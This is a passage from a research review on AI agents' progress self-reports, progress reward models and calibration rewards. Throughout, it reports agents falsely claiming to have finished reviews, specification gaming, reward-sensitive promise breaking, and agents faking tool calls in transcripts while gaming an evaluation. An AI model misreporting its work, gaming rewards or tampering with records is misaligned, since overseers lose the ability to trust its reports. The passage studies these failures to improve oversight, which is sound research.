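Limited ability probably explains cases like the misdirected push, but it explains the file reviews in OverclaimBench less well. The files fit within the proprietary models' context windows, and the record showed which ones an agent had opened. Smyth and colleagues also found that within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were about as likely as less capable ones to give a misleading report once a review was incomplete. If limited ability were the main cause, the more capable models would probably have done so less often.

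They offer two explanations based on training but tested neither. The first is specification gaming, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the developers wanted. Here, it would do so by claiming to have finished when the grader can't tell whether it has. An honest report of partial work might score lower, so training would discourage it. The incentive to make a false claim grows with the size of the job, because reading 240 proofs takes far more work than reading 5, but claiming to have read them takes no more.

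*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a similar problem in written answers that a model judge graded against a list of criteria. As reinforcement learning went on, the model being trained increasingly claimed that its answers met the criteria, even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge could still give these answers high scores. The researchers regraded the answers with a judge that had to quote the passage satisfying each criterion. They removed the credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading.

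A model may also become more responsive to what it expects graders to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared early and late training checkpoints from the lineage of OpenAI's o3. The researchers trained some versions to believe that the grader rewards completing tasks while the company's leaders want honesty, and others to believe the reverse. These beliefs made little difference to the early checkpoint. The late one broke its promises in a coding task in 9% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much more often when it believed the grader rewarded completion. It could evidently be honest on this task, but whether it was depended on what it expected to gain. The test put honesty in open conflict with finishing the task, so the result may not apply to an agent that skips a file without saying so.

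In the second explanation, the model could learn the wrong goal even if the grader made no mistakes. Suppose every training task was short enough that the model always did the work it reported. "Do the work" and "report that the work is done" would then have earned the same rewards, so training couldn't have favoured either. A model that had learned the second goal would behave differently only on a job too long or tedious to finish. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. To fix it, developers would have to add tasks that agents often leave unfinished and check the reports against the work, because better grading of the same short tasks wouldn't separate the two goals.

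Training often gives a run a single score at the end, which could make the problem worse under either explanation. If an agent does 90% of the work well and then claims to have finished all of it, the run may score highly, and training would reinforce the false claim along with the good work. Letting the grader read the whole transcript would help it catch the claim, but a single score might still not separate the claim from the good work.

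Greenblatt thinks the agents he used had picked up a jumble of habits that scored well in training. He doubts that they were pursuing one coherent goal, and he sees no deliberate sabotage. One of these habits makes it harder to distinguish an agent that doesn't know about a fault from one that doesn't report it. Agents seemed reluctant to test the whole program, even when he asked them to, and preferred narrow tests that were likely to pass. He guesses that failed tests had gone along with low rewards in training. If he is right, an agent like this wouldn't know about the faults a full test would have revealed, because training had taught it not to look for them.

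### Reading progress from a model's activations

Researchers can also look for knowledge inside the model instead of relying on what it writes. At each layer, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from these numbers, such as whether a run will succeed. If the probe predicts accurately on runs it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about that fact, regardless of what the model writes.

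In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) divided models' reasoning on maths problems into ten equal stretches and trained probes to tell which stretch a token came from. The best probe was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but only 21.2% of the time on reasoning longer than any it had trained on. They caution that the probes may have picked up on position in the text and typical length rather than progress towards a solution. Reasoning that goes in circles and ends without a solution is also divided into ten stretches, so a token's stretch doesn't show how close the model is to solving the problem.

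Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues probed two open models that had each attempted 500 software repairs ten times. They tested whether probes could predict, from activations after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns, which attempts at the same repair would succeed. The average AUROC was 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other, where 0.5 is chance. The probes could detect the length of the run and the software project almost perfectly, so the probing method itself worked. An agent ten turns into a repair may not have done anything yet that decides the outcome. It should be easier to detect whether the agent has opened a particular file, because that depends only on what it has already done.

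Much higher scores can also be misleading. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified reports in runs by a Gemini agent. The probe caught 56.8% of the falsified runs when the researchers allowed false alarms on 2% of ordinary turns, but only 18.9% when they allowed 1%. The researchers also took the activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read the Gemini agent's transcripts. The probe might therefore be useful as a monitor, but it can't show what Gemini represented internally when it wrote the reports.

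None of these probes is meant to detect which parts of a job an agent has left unfinished. The closest design is in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), which trained a separate probe for each fact about the state of a planning problem. For a file review, researchers could train probes to predict whether the agent has read a given file, and take the correct answers from the record of the run. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, has a control that would also be useful. It trains the same probes on shuffled labels to check that a powerful probe isn't just memorising its examples.

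If such probes could identify the unread files just before an agent falsely claimed to have read everything, on jobs unlike those used to train the probes, this would show that the information was in the model before anyone asked about it. An admission after the fact can't show that. Researchers still wouldn't know whether the model used the information when it wrote the report. To find out, they could alter the relevant activations and see whether the report changed.

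They would learn less from a failed probe. The model might hold the information in a form that a simple probe can't read. Or it might work out what is missing only when asked, which would also fit the immediate admissions that Greenblatt describes.

Such a study also needs runs with false reports. Ghosh planned to analyse the activations of a small model but had nothing to study, because the model didn't hide a failure in any of its 36 runs. Outside researchers can't read the activations of closed models, but they could study open-weight ones such as Qwen3.8-27B, which gave many misleading reports in OverclaimBench.

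## Training a separate model to estimate progress

A developer who doesn't trust an agent's report can use a second model to evaluate the work. Roboticists have developed this approach furthest, because a robot that learns by trial and error needs more feedback than a pass or fail at the end. With only a pass or fail, an attempt that drops the last of five cups counts the same as one that never touches a cup. A progress reward model takes a video of the attempt and scores how far the task has progressed, so that training can reward each advance.

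*Self-Monitoring Navigation Agent via Auxiliary Progress Estimation* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2019) built a progress monitor into an agent that followed written directions through realistic images of unfamiliar places. *The Regretful Agent* (2019), which builds on that agent, describes the monitor as trained to predict the distance from the goal. Distance was a natural measure of progress because the task was to reach a place. No such measure exists for folding a shirt, so researchers have to get progress labels another way.

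### Where the labels come from

A typical training example consists of some video, a written instruction and the correct progress at that moment. The model predicts progress as a number, and training adjusts the model to reduce the error. Some models instead predict the change in progress between two moments or say which of two attempts is better. As Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, predicted changes suit reinforcement learning, but errors can build up when the changes are added together.

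The easiest progress label to produce is a frame's position in a successful demonstration. Frame 30 of 100 is labeled 30%, so nobody has to annotate the frames. But *SARM* (2025) points out that flattening a T-shirt before folding it takes more or fewer motions depending on how the shirt lies, so equally flat shirts can get different labels.

Elapsed time is an even worse label when work stalls or comes undone. In one recording from *Event2Reward* (2026), a robot moving objects into a box spends 26.4 seconds trying to grasp a fork that stays on the table. If the whole video lasted 100 seconds, its progress label would rise by about 26 percentage points during those attempts. In another recording, a mug meant for a microwave falls and ends upside down outside it, even though a time label would keep rising to 100%. Some developers play demonstrations backwards to give the model examples of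 falling progress. However, a rewound video looks different from a real setback like the mug's fall, as Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*.

Marking the steps of each task gives better labels. If *k* of *n* steps are finished and the robot is a fraction *u* of the way through the next one, the label is:

*progress = 100 × (k + u) / n*

With two of four steps finished and the third half over, progress is 62.5%. A long pause can now distort only one step's share of the total. But *u* is usually still the fraction of the step's time that has passed, so the robot fumbling with the fork would still be credited with some progress, though less than before.

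Human annotators can also mark where the work goes wrong. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) uses marked stages and errors to produce training targets. In *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) assign credit to each action. An action that advances the task gets full credit, a failed attempt temporarily gets half, and a later action that undoes the work removes the credit for it.

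Suppose grasping a block is worth 2 points and placing it is worth 3. A failed grasp briefly raises progress to 20% before it returns to zero. A successful grasp raises it to 40%, and placing the block brings it to 100%. If the robot then knocks the block off the stack, progress falls again. The points depend on how long each type of action usually takes across the dataset, so a robot doesn't earn more by being slow. A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, drafts the list of actions, and people correct it.

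### How researchers measure the error

Mean absolute error is the average distance between predicted and true progress, in points on a scale from 0 to 100. An estimator that always predicts 50% would have an error of 25 points if the moments tested were spread evenly over the task.

Researchers also often measure rank correlation, which shows whether later moments get higher scores. But an estimator that only tracked elapsed time would get a perfect 1.0 on a successful demonstration. Xu and colleagues therefore also play each video backwards, where a good estimator's scores should fall. On their videos with several subtasks, the model VLAC-Cut had a correlation of 0.80 forwards but −0.65 backwards. The negative value means that its scores tended to rise when they should have fallen.

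Liang and colleagues tested 27 progress estimators on 1,117 videos of real robots, and in many of the videos the robot lost progress. No estimator detected these losses reliably. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol saw the frames in order, it detected only 24% of the losses, but only 26% of its reports were false. When it compared two frames at a time, it detected 36%, but two thirds of its reports were false. RynnValue-4B, a model trained to estimate progress, detected 51%, but about 85% of its reports were false.

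Placing an object in the wrong location was especially hard to detect because it looks like progress unless you check the instruction. The estimators were much better at comparing finished attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol's final scores identified the most complete attempt at a task at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for random choice. An estimator can therefore be good enough to choose between finished attempts but still be poor at monitoring work in progress.

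### Knowing which step is under way

A single image often can't show how far a task has come. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressCompass*, illustrate this with a robot that must move each of several red blocks to a green mat and back to its original place, from left to right. They distinguish three kinds of missing information:

- **State recall:** the image shows a block on its way back, but not which place it came from.
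- **Sequence tracking:** the image shows the middle block moving, but not whether the left one has already made its round trip.
- **Recurrence disambiguation:** the same event happens repeatedly, so images from different points in the task look alike.

The researchers collected 120 videos of 24 such tasks and divided them into 552 steps. When given the overall instruction, five progress reward models had mean errors of 15.6 to 31.0 points, even though some of them could use the whole history. When a robot pressed the same button eight times, one model gave nearly the same score after every press. The researchers then replaced the overall instruction with a description of the current step, including any information about earlier events that the model needed. Errors fell by 77–82%, to between 3.4 and 6.7 points.

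This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers wrote the descriptions by hand, marked where each step began and ended, and started each estimate from the true position of the step. The videos average 4.6 steps, so someone who knew the current step and always guessed its midpoint would be off by about 5.4 points, assuming steady progress within steps. Four of the five models did slightly better than that. When each estimate started from the model's last estimate in the previous step, the improvement ranged from 7% to 70%. Still, the experiment shows that most of the error came from not knowing which step was under way.

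ProgressCompass is meant to supply this information automatically. One general-purpose model names the current step and predicts what the scene should look like when the step is finished. A progress reward model, Robometer, scores the step, and another general-purpose model checks for the predicted result before the system moves to the next step. This setup reduced Robometer's error from 25.4 to 9.3 points without retraining it. When the checking model no longer received the predicted result, the error rose to 17.5, and the number of videos in which the system got stuck on a step rose from 7 to 40. Completion seems to be much easier to check when the model has a prediction of the finished scene.

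### A running list, and what happened when it became a reward

Another solution is to train the estimator to keep track of the steps itself. *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces R²VLM, a model that processes a few seconds of video at a time. After each clip, it updates a written list of finished and unfinished steps, then estimates progress from the list. It carries forward the list rather than the video, so each update takes about the same time however long the task has been running.

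The researchers first trained the model on worked examples. They then used reinforcement learning, with rewards for placing progress in the right step, for accuracy, for improving on its previous estimate and for recognising when the task was finished. They also paired videos with altered instructions that matched only the first few steps, to keep the model from treating a smoothly running video as a sign that the task was nearly finished.

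On simulated household tasks, R²VLM's mean error was 2.19 points, compared with 18.35 for GPT-5 and 16.27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither of which had been trained on these tasks. On videos of people doing real tasks, its error was 19.25 points. That was lower than GPT-5's 25.04, but not far below the 25 points from guessing the same value every time. The real scenes were messier, and people did the same task in different orders.

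The researchers then used changes in R²VLM's estimates as rewards for a simulated robot that had already learned some tasks:

| Reward used for further training | Tasks completed | Steps completed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42% | 2.20 |
| A reward only when a step was finished | 42% | 2.02 |
| Estimates from a general-purpose model | 37% | 1.87 |
| Estimates from R²VLM | 50% | 2.45 |

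Poor progress estimates were worse than none. Even R²VLM's estimates didn't increase the completion rate on the longest tasks, those with five steps, where it stayed at 23%. In a separate experiment, the researchers added a progress monitor to an older type of agent. With time-based labels, the agent's success rate on familiar scenes fell from 2.4% to 2.1%, while with R²VLM's estimates it rose to 3.4%. This supports the arguments against time-based labels, but only weakly, because the agent almost always failed either way.

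### Hesitation, setbacks and unfinished work

Xu and colleagues used their action credits to build LOOM, a benchmark of 300 robot videos that include hesitation, lost progress, recovery and unfinished attempts. They also trained an estimator, NimCritic, on more than 800 hours of video labelled the same way. A general-purpose model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, divides a long video into subtasks. NimCritic scores each one separately, and the system combines the scores, giving longer subtasks more weight.

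On videos with several subtasks, NimCritic scored 0.95 on a measure that combines the forward and backward correlations, while the best general-purpose model scored 0.74. Much of this lead seems to come from dividing up the video. RynnValue-4B scored 0.17 when given whole videos but 0.86 when given the same divisions as NimCritic. Part of that gain is probably automatic, because putting the subtasks in order already puts most of the scores in order. On videos with only one subtask, NimCritic scored 0.67, slightly below GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which both scored 0.69.

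LOOM also uses the labelling rules that NimCritic learned from, which may favour NimCritic. On an older public benchmark, NimCritic did best overall, but GPT-6 Sol was slightly better at ordering moments in the two sets of videos that contained setbacks (0.71 and 0.69, against 0.66 and 0.67 for NimCritic). NimCritic was more accurate at judging whether the attempts in those videos had succeeded (80% and 78%, against 63% and 58% for GPT-6 Sol). It has a separate output for completion, trained on its own labels, so it doesn't have to infer success from a high progress score.

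When the researchers added robot videos with mistakes to a smaller training dataset, accuracy on final success rose from 42% to 88%. Adding videos of people handling objects instead raised it almost as much, to 86%, so the mistakes themselves may not explain the whole gain.

### Estimates built from verified events

An estimator can also identify the events in an attempt before estimating progress. In *ARS* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), one agent watches a recorded attempt and proposes a timeline of events, such as "the robot grasps the pot", with frames as evidence. A second agent, which doesn't see the first agent's reasoning, re-examines the frames, corrects the timeline and then draws the progress curve. Failed attempts don't raise the curve, and setbacks lower it.

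To compare this with direct numerical prediction, the researchers gave the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, a single prompt asking for the progress shown in each frame, with the frames shuffled so that the model couldn't infer progress from their order. The test videos showed a robot moving one of two objects, and each video was paired with both a correct instruction and one that named the other object.

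| | Direct prediction | Verified events |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with time, correct instruction | 0.64 | 0.995 |
| Share of the video without false progress, wrong instruction | 90% | 92% |
| Final score for the right object minus highest score for the wrong one | 35 points | 90 points |

Both methods mostly avoided counting work on the wrong object as progress, but direct prediction was much worse at detecting progress on the right one. Some of the difference in correlation may come from the shuffling, and the event method also used far more computation. Results from specialised models show that the correlation can be misleading. Robometer's was 0.98, but its score rose 76% of the time that the robot was moving the wrong object. On average, R²VLM's highest score for the wrong object was 5 points above its final score for the right one.

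Hu and colleagues also used the estimates to choose which parts of 4,096 recorded attempts a robot should learn from. They compared versions of ARS with some of its checks removed:

| How the training data was chosen | Robot's success rate |
|---|---|
| All of it kept | 44.2% |
| ARS without closer inspection or verification | 45.4% |
| With closer inspection of selected frames | 52.3% |
| With inspection, and verification in the same context | 51.8% |
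| With inspection, and verification in a separate context | 57.9% |
| True progress, read from the simulator | 66.5% |

Having the model check its own timeline didn't help in the same context, but it did in a fresh one. Using R²VLM's estimates led to a success rate of 41.5%, lower than the rate from using all the data, so the estimates had helped earlier as a reward but didn't help here.

### What carries over to software and documents

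Several of these lessons also apply to coding agents. Their progress labels should be based on finished parts rather than elapsed turns, and should fall when a change breaks something that worked. If a task comes with acceptance checks, a developer can skip the learned estimator and compute progress as the fraction of checks passed, as *ProCredit* (2026) does.

An estimator for software agents also needs to know which step is under way. An agent opening the 50th of 80 files looks much like one opening the 5th, but a program can tell them apart exactly by reading the file names in the log. Building an estimate from verified events should also be easier with software agents, since the log already lists every command and its result. The estimator would still need to compare those events with the request. Otherwise it could miss mistakes like that of the agent that pushed its changes to the wrong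 repository, which is the software equivalent of moving the wrong object.

The survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues finds that in robotics, direct access to a task's state can work very well but is often unrealistic outside simulators and specially instrumented settings. Agents working in a code repository or a database routinely have that access.

Of the method's parts, scoring progress within a step depends most on the progress being physically visible. You can see how full a glass is, but a proof that an agent has half checked looks the same as one it hasn't read. This matters less when a job has many small parts. In a job with 80 files, for example, each file accounts for only 1.25 points. It matters more when one large part, such as finding the cause of a bug, takes most of the time and produces nothing visible until the end. The robot tasks were also short. LOOM's longer videos averaged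 51 seconds and 3.3 subtasks, so they provide little evidence about jobs that last for hours and grow as the agent discovers more work.

### Separate estimators and self-reports

A separate estimator and the agent doing the work have different evidence. The agent may have its plans and reasoning in its context, including a decision to skip something, but compaction may have removed the record of what it did. A separate estimator can read the full log and inspect the files, but only if the developer supplies them. The estimator also needs a way to answer "can't tell". None of the estimators Liang and colleagues tested could give that answer, and most of those that compared pairs of camera frames reported progress even when the frames showed nothing relevant.

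Self-reports take far less computation than a separate estimator. ARS needed about 25 model calls and nearly a million tokens of input to judge one recorded attempt of about 390 frames, and its developers consider it best suited to work that doesn't have to be done in real time. ProgressCompass took 115 seconds per video, or 40 when it processed several at once. An agent's report of its own progress may take a few dozen tokens. A developer could therefore ask the agent for one at every checkpoint and use a separate estimator only before accepting the final result, or on a sample of runs.

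The main reason to use a separate estimator is independence, but a second model doesn't guarantee it. A fresh context helped in ARS even though both agents used the same model, but the same-model reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' tests greatly overestimated the agent's success. Independence is easier to achieve with robot videos than with software, because a robot doesn't describe its work to the judge. A coding agent's transcript is full of such descriptions, and confident wording can mislead model judges. Developers could withhold the agent's messages and show the estimator only the request, the tool results and the files.

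Using the estimator as a training reward makes it even less independent, because the agent learns to produce whatever scores well. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment, *CriticHack*, which found that training a robot against a fixed reward model can make it succeed more often but also handle the wrong object more often. As with acceptance checks, developers who train on an estimator's scores should reserve a separate check for testing.

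## Training an agent to report its own progress

A developer can also train the agent itself to estimate its progress, which avoids running a second model. But much of the research on progress rewards is about training agents to make progress, not to estimate it. When an agent has finished 11 of 80 files, these methods reward it for finishing the twelfth rather than for reporting that 69 remain. An agent trained this way could get much better at the work without reporting more accurately how much is left.

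### Rewarding completed work

The training method in *ProCredit* uses the first kind of reward. After every turn, software reruns the task's acceptance checks and records the fraction that pass. The reward for turn *t* is the change in that fraction, multiplied by a constant:

*r_t = c(P_t − P_{t−1})*

In the experiments, *c* is 0.5. A turn that passes more checks earns a positive reward, one that breaks finished work earns a negative reward, and one that only looks something up earns zero. The agent gets one more point if it completes the whole task.

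Suppose a user wants her wake-up alarm moved to 6:00 and two others, Gym and Work, turned off. In one attempt, the agent reads the list of alarms and declares the job done. In a second, it moves the wake-up alarm and turns off Gym, but leaves Work on and declares the job done. In a third, it makes all three changes. A reward based only on the final outcome gives the first two attempts zero, so training can't favour the second over the first. With the progress rewards, the three attempts score 0, 0.33 and 1.5.

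The usual training methods have a model attempt each task several times and reinforce the attempts that beat the group's average. If every attempt fails, a reward based only on the outcome gives the model nothing to learn from. For the smallest model in the study, the attempts still differed in progress in about 55% of these failed groups.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on 90 AppWorld tasks. The table compares the share of test tasks they completed with the best result from any method that used only the final outcome:

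| Model size | Familiar apps: outcome only | Familiar apps: progress rewards | Some new apps: outcome only | Some new apps: progress rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 67.5% | 71.5% | 49.1% | 53.0% |
| 9 billion | 77.0% | 78.2% | 63.1% | 63.9% |
| 35 billion | 78.5% | 78.7% | 66.7% | 68.1% |

The progress rewards helped the smallest model most. At the larger sizes they led by only about a point, which could be due to chance because each method had only three training runs. The timing of the rewards also mattered. The smallest model did no better than with the basic outcome reward when the researchers added the final fraction of passed checks to an attempt's overall score instead of crediting the turns that had earned it.

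Discounting later rewards can lead agents to stop early. Many training methods do this, so early turns in a long run earn less credit than early turns in a short one. With a 5% discount per turn, the two smaller models took 9% and 20% fewer turns than with the basic outcome reward. Completion was about 3, 10 and 13 points lower at the three model sizes than with undiscounted progress rewards. It fell most on medium and hard tasks, because they needed the steps that discounting had discouraged.

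The study's main tests measured whether agents completed tasks, not whether they reported accurately on them. The reward doesn't train accurate reporting either. In the second alarm attempt, the agent's false declaration gets less credit than any earlier turn, but only because that turn passes no new checks and no reward follows it. The agent would have received the same credit if it had ended by reporting that Work was still on.

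### Learning to describe the current stage

Other researchers have trained agents to state their progress, though mainly to help the agents act. *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) started from recordings of successful runs. A language model identified the actions each run needed to succeed and wrote a short description of the progress each one represented. It also marked which observations the agent would need later. The researchers then trained an agent to produce, at each step, a decision on whether to keep the latest observation, a description of its current progress, and its next action.

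The trained agent works from the request, its progress description, the actions it has already tried at that stage, the actions available and the observations it has kept, rather than rereading its whole history. Across eight sets of tasks, including household chores and word games, it completed 81.0%, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier model trained on the same recordings. The difference is 15.6 percentage points, which the paper's headline reports as a relative gain of 23.9%. A version built on the older Llama 2 model still completed 78.2%, so a newer base model doesn't explain most of the gain.

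It would be easy to credit the progress descriptions with all of this, but a further experiment on household tasks suggests otherwise:

| How the researchers trained a small model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Imitate every action in successful runs | 48.5% |
| Imitate only the necessary actions | 80.5% |
| Replace each unnecessary action with the next necessary one | 84.5% |
| Also replace the full history with progress descriptions and selected notes | 90.0% |

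Most of the improvement came from choosing better actions to imitate, before the agent used any progress descriptions. The descriptions and notes added 5.5 points and halved the text the agent had to read.

The main results don't show how often the descriptions were correct. An agent can choose a good next action from a description that overstates what it has done, but that description would still mislead a user. As with compaction, errors in the descriptions could also last longer than in an agent that keeps its full history. The training examples all came from successful runs, so the agent couldn't learn from them how to describe a failing one. Jiang and colleagues expect it to adapt less well to rare failures.

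### Percentages judged in hindsight

An agent that states its progress as a percentage may do worse at the task. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, using WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. Before each action, the agent gave a percentage with a short reason, and the researchers added both to the prompt for its next action. In another version, the agent first saw examples from completed purchases, in which the same model had judged the progress at each step after learning the outcome.

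| Before each action | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No progress estimate | 57.4% | 42.8% |
| Agent estimates its progress | 53.5% | 36.3% |
| Agent estimates after seeing examples judged in hindsight | 59.6% | 47.3% |
| Same examples, with random percentages and invented reasons | 57.8% | 45.3% |

In one run, the agent without examples estimated its progress at 80% because it treated a colour as already selected. With examples, it estimated 45% at the same point and described the colour as available but not yet selected. An estimate like the first can do harm if the agent then acts as though the step were finished.

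Without examples, the agent could see the earlier conversation, including its previous estimates, when it made a new estimate, but with examples it saw only the request and the current page. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing earlier mistakes. Examples with random percentages also beat the baseline.

The researchers then built a training method, RePro, that uses hindsight. The agent estimates its progress as it works. After the run, it learns the outcome, reviews the whole record and re-estimates its progress at each step. RePro rewards the agent for increases in the hindsight estimates, agreement between the two sets of estimates, and success at the task.

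On WebShop, RePro raised average success for models of three sizes to 76–80%, from 67–75% with training that asked for progress percentages but didn't reward them. It also raised success on household tasks and a box-pushing puzzle. For the larger model on household tasks, though, only penalising badly formatted estimates worked as well (97.8%, against 97.5% for RePro).

These gains are in task performance. The researchers had no independent measure of true progress, so they couldn't test whether the estimates were accurate. Hindsight estimates differed between successful and failed runs by up to 32 percentage points on average, compared with at most about 2 for the other agents' live estimates. But the agent already knew the outcome when it made the hindsight estimates, so the larger gap is weak evidence of what it could have told a user during the run.

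The progress reward compares the agent's live estimates with its own later ones, not with the result of an acceptance check. An agent that reported 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% both during the run and in hindsight would get the maximum progress reward, even if the run failed. The trained agents didn't simply do this. The two larger models lowered their hindsight estimates sharply in 20% to 31% of failed runs, and almost never in successful ones. In successful runs, however, their estimates rose in nearly a straight line with the number of steps, which is hard to distinguish from counting turns.

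Training on outcomes, with no reward for estimates, made the agents better at shopping but did not make their percentages useful. Whether or not a run succeeded, the largest model's percentages hardly changed during it, and the smallest model's rose steadily.

Ma and colleagues also tried using the live estimate directly as a reward, so that an agent received a higher reward for reporting more progress. This raised completion in four of six comparisons but lowered it by 4 and 13 points in the other two. An agent rewarded this way has no reason to report a low number, even when it has done little.

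### Scoring a stated probability

Training an agent to report honestly requires a reward that depends on how closely its estimate matches an independent check. Suppose the agent gives a probability *q* that part of its task is finished. A check then finds that part finished (*f* = 1) or unfinished (*f* = 0), and the agent's reward falls by the squared error, *(q − f)²*, which forecasters call the Brier score.

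Let *p* be the true probability, meaning the share of such parts that turn out to be finished when the evidence looks the same to the agent. Its average loss is:

*p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)*

The agent's report affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so an honest report minimises the average loss. If the true probability is 0.6, the average loss is 0.24 for a report of 60%, 0.40 for 100% and 0.60 for 0%.

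Scoring each part separately also rewards an agent for knowing which parts are finished. In the earlier 80-file job, if the 11 opened files count as finished, an agent that claims to have finished all 80 loses 0.86 per file on average. An agent that gives every file a 14% chance of being finished loses 0.12, and one that correctly identifies the 11 loses nothing. If agents reported only an overall percentage, the last two would score the same.

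The flaw is in the second term, *p(1 − p)*, which depends on the agent's work rather than its report. An agent that does nothing and reports 0% is certain that the part is unfinished, so it loses nothing. An agent that works hard, has a 60% chance of success and honestly reports 60% loses 0.24 on average. Training on squared error alone therefore teaches an agent to avoid any work whose outcome it can't predict.

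The work therefore needs its own reward. If the agent also earns one point for a finished part, an honest agent's average reward is:

*p − p(1 − p) = p²*

This rises with the chance of success, so trying now is better than doing nothing. The next table gives the average reward for one part under three schemes. In the first, the grader reads only the final report and believes it, so the reward is *q*.

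| What the agent does | Grader believes the report | Squared error only | Finished work minus squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and reports 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing, and reports 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Work with a 60% chance of success, and reports 60% | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| The same work, and reports 100% | 1.00 | −0.40 | 0.20 |

Under the first scheme, an agent that does nothing and claims to have finished gets as much reward as one that does the work. Under the second, an agent gets the most reward by doing nothing and admitting it. The third is the only scheme that rewards an agent most for doing the work and reporting it honestly.

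If the developer multiplies the squared error by more than 2.5, an agent with a 60% chance of success earns less by making an honest attempt than by doing nothing. The logarithmic score also makes honesty the best report, but it has no upper limit on the loss. An honest attempt at 60% would lose 0.67 on average, more than the 0.60 it earns from the work, so the agent would again earn more by doing nothing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with a suitably bounded penalty, a model answering questions does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance of being right.

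All of this assumes the check is sound. If a test passes unfinished work, the agent gets more reward for predicting the test result than for describing the work accurately. If a grader reads the run's record, the agent must also be unable to alter that record. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the agents that hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to game an evaluation. Some of these agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

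### When prediction crowds out the work

Rewarding an agent for accurate predictions can ruin its task performance, even when the reward is small compared with the reward for success. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) studied agents doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The agents earned 10 points for completing a task and a small bonus when their predictions of what they would observe next became more accurate. In runs that kept this bonus under a standard training method, the agents settled into situations that were easy to predict, so prediction accuracy approached 100% while task success fell to almost zero.

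The training method, GRPO, explains much of this. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. When every attempt fails, they all get zero for success, so most of the remaining variation may come from small differences in their prediction bonuses. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges these differences, so bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 come out the same as bonuses of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

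Reducing the bonus therefore didn't help. Wang tried three sizes, the largest ten times the smallest, and the final success rate was 1% or less each time. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought the success rate back to that of agents trained without the bonus.

These agents predicted observations rather than their own progress, and the bonus wasn't a squared error. Still, an agent rewarded for accurate progress estimates could fail in a similar way on tasks it rarely completes, because progress is easy to estimate accurately in a run where nothing happens. Adding partial credit for passed checks still needs testing, but it should reduce this risk, because the reward for a failed attempt would then depend on how much work the agent did as well as how accurately it estimated that work.

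### Calibration rewards in question answering

Damani and colleagues tested the combined reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. The model answered a question and stated its confidence. It earned one point for a correct answer, minus the squared error of its confidence. The training questions required facts from two paragraphs, but the researchers had removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often had to detect that information was missing.

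| | Rewarded for correct answers only | Also rewarded for accurate confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Average calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Calibration error on six other sets of questions | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC on those sets | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The model became far better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. For deciding what to check, the rise in AUROC is more valuable than the better calibration. The model trained only on correct answers gave confidence scores that separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and recalibration alone couldn't have fixed that. The new reward improved the ranking, including on questions unlike those in training, but with an AUROC of 0.68 the model still ranks many wrong answers above right ones.

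In the same experiment, the researchers also tried replacing the stated confidence of the model trained only on correct answers with the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. These gave an AUROC of 0.72 on the training task, so that model had information about which answers were right that its stated confidence didn't convey. The calibration reward may have taught the model to express information that it would have had anyway. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the word probabilities reached only 0.60 outside the training task.

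The trained model also did about as well as a separate classifier of the same size, which had an AUROC of 0.66 and a calibration error of 0.07 on the training task. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use self-reports instead of running a second model.

Long jobs are very different from single questions, where the model gives one answer and states its confidence immediately after working it out. An agent reviewing 80 files must keep track of many parts over hours, perhaps after its software has shortened its history, and it can choose to leave some of them out. A closer test would have the agent give a probability for each part and score these probabilities against acceptance checks like those in *ProCredit*. None of the experiments described here did this.

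### Separating the report from the work

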